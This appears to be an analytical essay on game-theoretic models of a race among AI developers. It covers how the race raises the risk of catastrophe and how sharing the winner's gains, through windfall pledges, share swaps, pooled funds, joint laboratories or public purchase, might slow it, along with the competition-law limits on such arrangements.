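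If one developer takes a month longer, discounting costs it 0.25% of its payoff. Its chance of winning also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which takes 1.7 from its expected 67, or another 2.5%. The delay is worthwhile for the developer only if it reduces H by at least 0.0275, since that raises its chance of survival by about 2.75%. But the delay makes its two rivals safer by the same amount, and it ignores their benefit. The total benefit to the three therefore has to reach about 8.3% before any one of them will slow down by a month. Gan calls this the racing hurdle and divides it into three parts:

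| Part of the hurdle | Formula for n developers | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard to rivals that the developer ignores | (n − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(n − 1)π | 7.5 |

π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. A rule that slows everyone down together removes the last two parts, because nobody loses ground, somebody still wins the prize, and the rule accounts for the danger to all three. The delay then has to be worth only 0.25% a month.

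| Case | Computing power for capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but the prize is a quarter of what is at stake | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| A common rule allows up to 12 months' delay | 8% | 30 months | 47% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the best pace for the group | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

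After allowing for survival and discounting, the 200 at stake is worth about 48 to the three developers if they race and about 158 if they follow the common rule. Racing therefore loses them about 70% of the value they could have had, before counting research spending. In Loury's race the firms lose the prize by spending too much, but here they lose most of it by making a catastrophe more likely.

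In the second row of the table, the prize is 50 and each business is worth 50 without it. This would be the case if the developers agreed to share half of the original prize equally. Other models study this arrangement in more detail. Halving the advantage of a head start would have the same effect on the hurdle, because the hurdle depends on κ multiplied by π.

Restraint by a single developer achieves less. If one developer slows to the common-rule pace, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Extra safety work also has a limited effect while the race continues. If all three put 25% of their computing power into safety, they also raise capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%.

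Gan finds that if developers published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. They would all work from the same results, so none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also bring forward everyone's finishing date and add to everyone's danger in the same proportion, so none would have a reason to go faster than the group wants.

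This result requires developers to publish everything immediately. A developer that published six months late would still have odds about 1.6 times as good against each rival, and one that kept some research private would again have a reason to speed up. Publication would also help foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

### A contest fitted to an assumed race

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research. At that pace, one more month of delay would be worth 8.3%. Discounting and the ignored hazard explain only 0.75 percentage points of this, so Gan set the strength of the contest to supply the other 7.5. That is how much the contest would have to matter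 for developers to race this fast, not a measurement of how much real developers care about leading.

The 50% assumption is plausible. Research and training made up about 60% of the computing costs that Epoch AI lists for Anthropic in 2025, though this includes safety research. The common-rule pace is harder to picture, because 0.06% is close to a complete halt. In the model, the developers still finish because their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, making it almost 3,000 times as large after 69 months.

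The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers instead first take full account of the danger their work creates for others, their hurdle falls from about 8.3% to 2.75% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%. Removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the benefit of going slower needs three times as much benefit to make up for any loss, including lost ground in the contest.

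The contest also matters less if a full-speed race is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe.

| | Main case | Lower-hazard case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when racing | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Racing hurdle, percent a month | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
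| Share of the gap due to the contest, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

In the lower-hazard case, the ignored hazard is the larger cause on average. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the ignored hazard alone would make developers race faster than Gan assumed, so the contest isn't needed to explain the race. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites are 5–10%, although the questions weren't specifically about a race at full speed. Someone who accepts those lower figures has much less reason, on this model, to expect a smaller prize to make the race safer.

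### How many developers

In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers and 81% with four or five. With more rivals, each developer has more to gain by getting ahead and takes into account a smaller share of the benefit of slowing down.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms make the race riskier. In its model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed.

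When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. The two developers in the earlier example, who race for an average result of −25, are in the same position. Staying out of a contest usually limits a firm's losses, but here it doesn't protect a developer from the disaster.

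The effect of giving each firm more resources also changes at the critical number of firms. More resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but when there are fewer firms than that, they put enough of the extra into safety to lower the risk. Restricting every developer's computing power could therefore make a small industry more dangerous.

The researchers are more hopeful than Gan about what one firm's restraint can achieve. In their model, if a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals slow down too, and all the firms may be better off. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. When the prize is small compared with the rest of the business, rivals can speed up if one firm shows a little restraint.

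Whether more competitors increase the danger depends on the model. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studied players who may all be destroyed if their activity passes an unknown threshold. In that model, having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes them less reckless. A merger that reduces four developers to three could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which model is closer to the truth.

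### When danger slows the race without sharing

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one pace for the whole race, so none can reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms observe each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

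For example, suppose a firm's own progress at full speed adds 8 percentage points a year to its profit growth, and its rival's subtracts 4. If both race, each firm's profits grow by 4% a year. Safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, so if both slow to that safe pace, each firm's profits grow by 2%. But if only one slows down, its profits don't grow at all, because its own progress adds 4 points and its rival's subtracts 4.

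Each firm loses 2 percentage points of growth if both slow down, and a firm that slows down alone loses 4. Suppose racing ahead of safety brings a constant hazard. If the hazard is below 2% a year, the firms can't sustain the safe pace, because either would do better by racing. Between 2% and 4%, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 4%, two firms that start level at the edge of safety can still sustain the safe pace. Racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

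Neither firm pays the other or promises it a share of future profits. A firm that is ahead may wait for its rival to catch up, and then both keep to the safe pace. In the middle range, each firm can also deter the other from breaking away by threatening to race forever. But a leader that is already far beyond the safe level may keep racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

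Here one firm's decision to slow down can change what the other does, so the shared danger doesn't cancel out as it did in the two-developer example. The firms count only their own lost profits, so restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose firms can see only the models their rivals have deployed, and each deploys a model six months after building it. If safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that breaks away gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. In the middle range, the safe pace is an equilibrium only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Visibility increased spending in Hinnosaar's contest, where firms couldn't revise their budgets. AI developers can change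 course, so seeing their rivals' progress can help them slow down.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that restraint is also possible when stopping is permanent. In its model, the danger comes only from further progress, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both go at least as far as a firm whose rival never starts, but no further than the point where the danger of advancing outweighs the gain from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped. With the figures from one of the paper's examples, a firm with no active rival stops after 1.9 units of time, by which time there is a 44% chance that disaster has struck. Two competing firms may continue for up to 3.5 units, which raises the chance to 78%.

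If each firm takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. The same can happen if each thinks its rival may be the kind of firm that will never stop, whatever the danger. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race forever. Faster detection can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first is safe only when detection is very fast.

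## Models in which AI developers share the winner's gains

In Gan's model, developers race more slowly and face a lower chance of catastrophe when they share part of the prize. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already studied a simpler race, in which teams cut safety to get ahead. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety is the first to build a powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster harms every team.

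A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity". When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

### How a lead becomes safety

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one has a lead of d. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore stays behind as long as:

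s ≤ d/e

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, or full safety if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the winner's AI has a 30% chance of being safe. Halving e doubles that chance to 60%.

Enmity (e) can come from financial interest alone, without hostility. If two companies care only about money and the winner has to give the loser a third of the gains, losing is worth half as much as winning, so e is 0.5. If they split the gains equally, e is zero and the leader takes every precaution.

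The table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

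Lower enmity always makes the race safer, but it helps less with five teams. When capabilities are public, this is because the top two of five teams are usually close together, so the winner can take few precautions without losing its lead. The race is more dangerous when capabilities are public than when teams know nothing about them, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging.

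### Pledging the prize to good causes

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to this race, under which developers promise in advance to donate a share of any extremely large profits from AI. The donations go to good causes, not to the losing developers, but they still narrow the gap between winning and losing because the losers may also value what the donations achieve.

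Let t be the share that the winner donates and w the "donation enmity", which measures how bad a donation is compared with a disaster. If w is 0.2, a firm values a dollar donated at 80% of a dollar of its own profit. The clause then multiplies e by:

(1 − t)/(1 − tw)

Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.3 and e = 1. If the firms pledge half of the prize and w is 0.2, the factor is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The winner's safety rises from 0.30 to 0.54. The leader's expected payoff, including the value it places on the donation, rises from 0.30 to 0.49, and the follower's rises from 0 to 0.22.

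A pledge to causes that the firms don't value at all would achieve nothing. With w = 1 the factor is 1, because the donation makes success less valuable to the winner but leaves the loser no better off relative to the winner. Paying the rival directly would still work in that case. In the example, the winner could reach the same safety level by giving the rival about 31% of the gains. The leader would then expect 0.37 and the follower 0.17. Both do better with the donation, because each values the donated money at 80%, whereas only one of them can keep a payment.

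Whether firms want to join depends on how dangerous the race would otherwise be. If they already know that the lead is 0.3, the leader does best with the smallest pledge that gives full safety, 74% of the prize, which raises its payoff from 0.30 to 0.85. If s is the winner's safety without a clause, some pledge benefits the leader whenever w is at most 1/(1 + s). Here that limit is 0.77, so the leader would sign even if it valued a donated dollar at only a quarter of one it kept. A leader that would have been fully safe anyway gains nothing from a pledge.

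Firms can also sign a clause before they know who is ahead. In the two-team race with public capabilities and e = 1, each firm expects 0.17 from racing, so each gains by pledging the entire prize as long as w is below 0.83. With five firms the limit is 0.97. In a safer race that Bova and colleagues treat as typical, the limit is about 0.4. They find that firms would rarely want to withdraw from a clause they had signed early once they learned their positions, although the leader might want to weaken it.

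The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This prevents a firm from staying out and keeping its winnings while its rivals are bound to donate, but it also lets any one firm block the arrangement. The signatories also have to trust the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues accept that a firm with such powerful technology might be able to obstruct the courts.

### How large a share the follower needs

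David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* asks how much the loser must receive to stop two players from deploying artificial general intelligence too early. The value of deploying it, V, changes as the technology develops. The leader, who deploys first, pays a cost of I. With probability p the deployment is safe, and the follower receives a share S of the value. Otherwise each player loses D. Their expected payoffs are:

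Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The disaster term cancels when a player compares leading with following, as in the earlier race between two developers. Leading is better when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)p).

Suppose p is 0.8, D is 10 and I is 1. If the winner takes everything, the players deploy as soon as V reaches 1.25, even though the leader expects a loss until V reaches 3.75. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Deployment isn't worthwhile for the two players together until V reaches 6.25, because each would lose 10 in a disaster.

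The share that makes them wait until deployment benefits the pair is:

S* = (1 − p)D/(I + 2(1 − p)D)

In the example this is 2/5, or 40%.

| Follower's share | Players deploy when V reaches | Leader breaks even when V reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 40% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 45% | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| 50% | Never | 7.5 |

The threshold depends on the difference between the two shares, so a modest share causes little delay. Most of the delay comes as the split approaches equality, where a small mistake in the split has a large effect. At 45%, the players wait until deployment is worth twice as much as it needs to be.

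The right share also depends on the size of the disaster. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) shows that the suicide region exists whenever D exceeds IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − p)). With a 40% share, that limit is exactly 10 in the example. If each player would lose 20 in a disaster, a 40% share would still let them deploy at an expected loss, and preventing this would require a share of 44%. Tan recommends setting the share too high rather than too low, because a late deployment only postpones the benefits, while a catastrophe may be permanent.

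Tan's other remedy is a deposit that the leader forfeits if it deploys an unsafe system. A deposit of 20, twice each player's loss in a disaster, would also raise the threshold to 6.25. No company or country could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so Tan treats smaller deposits as a complement to sharing.

### A cost that only the leader pays

In this model, sharing delays deployment only because the leader alone pays I. Under an equal split, each player receives half of the value whoever goes first, so each would rather the other did, and nobody deploys, however valuable the technology becomes. The same waiting game can arise when patent law lets a second inventor share the market.

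Frontier developers all spend heavily before anyone wins. If the two players split the cost of 1 equally, whoever deploys, leading is better than following at any positive V, as long as the follower's share is below half. A 40% share would then no longer delay deployment.

When the players instead split both the value and the cost equally, each receives half of their combined net gain, whoever goes first. If the alternative is that nobody deploys yet, neither player wants to deploy before V reaches 6.25, and both are willing to afterwards. Equal sharing can therefore give the players the right incentive without making them wait forever, but only if they share costs as well as gains.

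Sharing also works less well if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each believes that its own deployment has an 80% chance of being safe, but its rival's only 75%. Letting the rival go first then adds 0.5 to the expected disaster loss. With a 40% share, the players deploy once V reaches 2.8, instead of 6.25. If each puts its rival's chance at 70%, the extra expected loss from waiting equals the whole cost of deploying, and even an equal split doesn't make them hold back. Tan calls this motive for deploying first the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the players most worried about catastrophe may be the quickest to deploy.

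### When both players can wait

Tan compares going first with going second and leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys, which is why the size of the disaster appears not to matter. The table adds that possibility to the example, with V at 3 and no sharing. It assumes that each player is equally likely to be first if both try to deploy, and that each gets a payoff of zero if both wait.

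| One player's choice | Its payoff if the rival waits | Its payoff if the rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Wait | 0 | −2.0 |

Tan is right that a player should deploy if it expects its rival to deploy, but it should wait if it expects its rival to wait. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on trust. In this example, waiting is better if a player thinks its rival is less than 46% likely to deploy. If each player would lose 20 instead of 10 in a disaster, that limit rises to 79%, so a bigger disaster does encourage restraint. Keeping the loss at 10 but giving the follower a 20% share raises the limit from 46% to 83%. Sharing can therefore make restraint much easier even when the share is too small to eliminate Tan's suicide region.

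*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes mutual restraint from the start. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and acceleration by either imposes a cost of c on both. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 20% chance of coming first. Each country expects 60 if both hold back, while a country that accelerates alone expects 84 before subtracting c, so mutual restraint is stable only if c is above 24. If the winner gave 20 to the loser, c would only have to be above 12. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium in either case, so the countries still have to agree on the better outcome.

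Tan replies that this describes the choice before a race begins, whereas a country already in a race must assume that its rival will keep accelerating. The calculation is right for a player that is certain of this, but that certainty is assumed and doesn't follow from the payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms that can see each other and change speed may restrain themselves when the danger is high enough.

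The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives a rule for when a mutual pause is stable. If one player pauses, the other gains by building alone only if the chance of disaster is below the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the loss from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%. Making the winner give away half of its gains would lower the limit to about 5%. What the loser receives doesn't affect this limit, but it reduces the harm to a player who wrongly trusts its rival to pause.

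Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise find, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that a smaller winner's advantage makes a pause stable even when a disaster would do less harm. The two states in their model can differ in capability, so the stronger state may pause because it fears a catastrophe while the weaker one races because it sees a chance to overtake. A sharing rule that persuades the leader to pause may therefore be too weak to persuade the state behind it.

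### Trading knowledge for restraint

All of these sharing rules need someone to make the winner pay, and Kapelko points out that no world authority exists to do so. Kapelko proposes a voluntary body that would arrange cooperation between laboratories, charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on safety research. This helps only if the research doesn't also speed up the race.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, look for a pact between two states that needs no outside enforcer. The states accumulate ordinary AI discoveries, any of which may bring a transformative breakthrough. Research sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the pact, the laggard stops this research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, both return to racing permanently.

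The leader gains because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first and no longer risks accidents in its rival's laboratories. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but receives tested technology without paying for the research.

For the pact to hold, the laggard must be far enough behind to accept second place, and the leader must have reason to keep sharing. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, because a distant laggard will either accept the pact or drop out if there isn't one. When they are worth more, even a distant laggard will keep researching unless it gets something in return, and a leader that is far ahead may prefer to let it do so rather than share. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact holds if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more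 behind, the leader would rather stop sharing. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the pact fails whatever the gap.

In that example, losing the race lowers the laggard's payoff by 4 in every later period. If the reduction is only 1, the pact fails whatever the gap between the two developers, because the leader has less to fear from a race and won't share its knowledge. In the models of prize sharing, by contrast, reducing the loss from defeat encourages restraint. A promise to compensate the loser could therefore undermine a pact to share knowledge.

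The leader could offer money instead, but as its research advanced, the laggard would eventually fall too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it happens, so the leader has little reason to pay. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to threaten a race. Cash payments are most likely to fail where discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off, though in some other cases only cash works.

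The pact can hold even if neither side sees everything the other does. If the leader can't detect secret research, the pact can still hold when accidents are severe or likely, or when the breakthrough is distant, because cheating then gains the laggard little. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. This kind of pact may break down through bad luck, because a leader that has found nothing new for a long time can run out of discoveries to share and appear to be cheating.

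Stafford and Trager cite as a precedent the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of weapons, and the promise of civilian help came after other countries objected. Some of those countries could have built a bomb within a decade, which gave the superpowers a reason to offer them something in return.

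Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, but security guarantees from allies also helped limit the number. Some historians doubt that the treaty was a bargain of this kind. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Shared AI knowledge could likewise help a laggard return to the race, and the pact works only if the leader fears that return.

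Two developers that are almost level may be poor candidates for such a pact. The leader has few older discoveries that its rival lacks, and when the stakes are high, the rival has too good a chance of winning to give up. When the stakes are moderate, the pact sometimes holds even if the laggard is only one discovery behind, although Stafford and Trager warn that this may be an artefact of counting knowledge in whole discoveries.

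## Ways to divide the gains among near-rival AI developers

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. They said competitive pressure stops any laboratory from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Dividing the gains can ease that pressure, but some proposals for spreading AI wealth would leave the gap between the rewards for first and second place almost unchanged.

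### Pledges and public ownership

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, the pledge that Bova and colleagues modelled. It applies only if a developer's profits reach a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and the clause applies to profits above 1% of that, or $1.2 trillion. A developer making $500 billion in profit a year would owe nothing, however far it led its rivals. The clause therefore covers a runaway winner but has little effect on a race for ordinary market leadership.

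RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* describes two later American proposals. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers. A public fund would own half of each company and pay every American a dividend. OpenAI published a paper in spring 2026 calling for a public wealth fund, with AI companies supplying the initial money.

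The Sanders tax would take the same proportion from the winner and the losers. In Gan's model this doesn't slow the race, because halving everything a developer might own leaves the relative gain from speed unchanged. The table applies Gan's formula to the earlier example of three developers and a prize of 100. The higher the racing hurdle, the less willing each developer is to slow down.

| Rule | Prize as a share of everything at stake | Racing hurdle, percent a month |
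|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 50% | 8.3 |
| A public fund takes half of every developer | 50% | 8.3 |
| The winner gives half the prize to outside causes | 33% | 5.8 |
| The three developers split half the prize equally | 25% | 4.5 |
| The three developers split the whole prize equally | 0% | 0.75 |

Paying rivals slows the race more than paying outsiders, because it raises the payoff from losing as well as lowering the payoff from winning. When the three developers split half the prize, the winner gives up 33 after receiving its own share. It would have to donate 67 to outsiders to reach the same hurdle. This assumes that developers place no value on what the donations achieve.

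A public fund might still slow the race if it could vote its shares. It would own half of every developer, so it would gain nothing when one took customers from another. But people at the RadicalxChange discussion behind the essay worried that politicians or companies could capture such a fund, and that a public with a stake in AI might stop objecting to how companies use it.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

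OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, March 2026) still treated this as a current commitment.

OpenAI would give up its own chance of winning, and the leading project would receive its help. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and doesn't promise OpenAI a share of the gains. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that, under the charter, OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build AGI that benefits everyone. A company that fully believed this would have almost no "enmity" in Armstrong and colleagues' sense.

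The promise to stop could make the early part of the race more intense for companies that care mainly about profit. Suppose the first of two developers to come within two years of success normally has a 70% chance of winning a prize of 100. Being first is then worth 70 and being second is worth 30, a gap of 40. Now suppose OpenAI will stop if its rival gets there first, but the rival hasn't promised the same. For OpenAI, being first is worth 70 and being second is worth nothing. For the rival, being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 30, so the gap is 70 for both. The rival could bring it back to 40 by agreeing in advance to pay OpenAI 30 for stopping.

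Felstead also points out that the charter doesn't define which projects count as safety-conscious or how close to AGI they must be. OpenAI could therefore keep racing without clearly breaking its word.

### Swapping shares or pooling profits

Developers could also exchange shares before anyone knows who will win. Suppose each of two developers owns 20% of the other, and its managers maximise the company's value, including that stake. If the prize is 100, the winner gains 100 and the loser gains 20 through its stake, so winning is worth 80 more than losing. In the standard contest, each would spend 20 instead of 25.

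A cash payment of 20 from the winner to the loser would reduce spending more than a share swap would. The payment comes out of the winner's own income, so it would reduce the gap between winning and losing to 60 and each developer's spending to 15. After a share swap, the winning company's managers still pursue its whole profit, even though a fifth of it belongs to the rival.

OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). At those values, 20% of OpenAI would be worth $280 billion, the same as 14% of Anthropic. A swap of equal value would therefore give Anthropic a larger share in OpenAI's success than OpenAI had in Anthropic's.

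Each developer would pay a fixed fraction of its AI profits into a pooled fund every year, and the fund would divide the money among its members. This suits a race in which the lead keeps changing, because nobody has to decide when the race ends. A developer might pay more than it receives one year and do the reverse the next. However, members would have to agree on what counts as an AI profit. A company that uses its best model to improve a search engine could report the income as advertising revenue.

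### A joint laboratory

If developers did their research together, none could finish before another. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one. Both governments would put their AI investment into the new lab, which would build one base model and adapt it separately for each country.

If the two countries simply shared their best models, which cost almost nothing to copy, either might secretly keep a better one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world, so that each country knows it has access to the most advanced AI. They also want the countries to divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a country with the same model but 10,000 times less computing power could run far fewer copies and would gain much less from it.

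Members of such a laboratory share the costs as well as the gains, which avoids the waiting game in Tan's model. They also stop repeating one another's failed experiments. But unless all the serious competitors join, the laboratory has to outspend every developer outside it to stay ahead, so the race continues. A single laboratory may also try fewer approaches than several would.

Companies could set up something similar without their governments. Felstead lists several possible forms of cooperation, including sharing computing power for safety work and jointly building models for safety tests. A joint laboratory for commercial models would go much further than either.

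### Buying the leading model

A government could buy the leading model and let other developers use it, but applying the auction Kremer designed for patents to AI models creates new difficulties. The highest bidder would probably be the nearest rival, so in the occasional case where the model is actually sold to that bidder, one company could own the two best models. If the government waited several years to judge the model's value, as Kremer suggested for patents, the model would be obsolete by the time it bought it. And if the government published a dangerous model, it could not take it back.

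Like a patent buyout, the purchase would pay only the winner and take customers from near-rivals. It would also make developers race harder if they expected a generous price.

RadicalxChange discusses another way to set the price, in which a developer would name a price for any model above a certain level of capability and pay a yearly fee based on that price. The government could force a sale at that price at any time. With a 5% fee, a developer that names $100 billion would pay $5 billion a year. Naming $40 billion would save it $3 billion a year, but the government could then buy the model for $40 billion. Taiwan used a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977.

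In another version, a public trust would own the model and license it to an operator that had passed a safety review. A more capable operator could take over the licence by paying the price the current operator had named. A near-rival could thus buy the use of the winner's model. RadicalxChange acknowledges that the highest bidder may be the company that can make the most money from the model, and that company may not use it in the way the public wants.

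### Membership and enforcement

| Arrangement | Who benefits | Can newcomers join? | What sets each share | Do members gain by letting others spend? | Why would the winner pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Outside causes | Yes, by signing | A percentage of very large profits | No | It signed a contract |
| Public fund | Citizens | Only if the law covers new developers | An equal dividend | No | The fund already holds shares |
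| OpenAI's promise | The leading project | Any project that OpenAI accepts | Case-by-case agreement | Possibly, if helpers receive a share | It has promised nothing |
| Share swap | Developers that swap | Yes, by another swap | Size of each stake | A little | Rivals already hold shares |
| Pooled fund | Recognised developers | Only if members admit them | Equal shares or measured output | Yes, if shares are nearly equal | It signed a contract |
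| Joint laboratory | Members | Only if members admit them | Agreed access to models and computing power | Yes | Members already have the model |
| Public purchase | The model's owner | Yes, with a good enough model | An auction or a price the owner names | No | The government pays instead |

The hardest part of running a pooled fund would be deciding who counts as a near-rival. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, counted at least five frontier laboratories and said that one overtook another on some test every week. If the fund paid every developer within 18 months of the leader, it would have to include many makers of open-weight models. A six-month limit would exclude most of them, but some would miss it by only a few weeks.

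Even if a follower finishes soon after the leader, that doesn't prove it would have succeeded alone. It may have learned from the leader's published work or trained its model on answers from the leader's model. The fund could avoid this problem by choosing its members before the race, but then it would need a rule for newcomers. Charging newcomers the current value of membership would protect existing members, though a small developer might not be able to afford it.

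Contributions are also hard to measure. Paying developers by test scores encourages them to train for the tests, paying by research spending rewards duplication, and paying by revenue gives most of the money to whoever is already ahead. Equal shares avoid these problems, but the winner must still get a bonus to keep members working. In a joint laboratory, members might withhold their best researchers and ideas.

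The share-based arrangements have an advantage when payment is due. RadicalxChange argues that transfers funded by AI profits last only as long as they suit politicians, whereas ownership is harder to take away. A winner could still try to move its best model into a new company that its rivals didn't own. Developers that swap shares would need contracts to prevent this, and they would rely on the same courts to enforce those contracts as they would to enforce a promise to pay cash.

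### What competition law allows

A profit pool works by making rivals compete less hard, which American competition law tries to prevent. The Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others.

In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that set prices together and split their profits in a fixed ratio. The court objected to the split partly because it gave each paper less reason to compete for readers and advertisers. A year later, Congress allowed some arrangements of this kind for newspapers in financial trouble. AI developers that wanted to pool profits might need a law of their own, and they would have difficulty claiming financial trouble. Share swaps and joint laboratories could also break merger law if they substantially reduced competition.

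Safety cooperation is much less risky, since companies that test one another's models or report accidents can still compete for customers. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025, they used only models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have done this because they feared regulators.

An agreement to pause is harder to defend because it restricts output. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats some joint research more leniently and limits damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers, last for a limited time and remain open to review. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it could also raise legal problems. Deciding alone to stop competing would probably be legal, but helping the rival would require an agreement with it.

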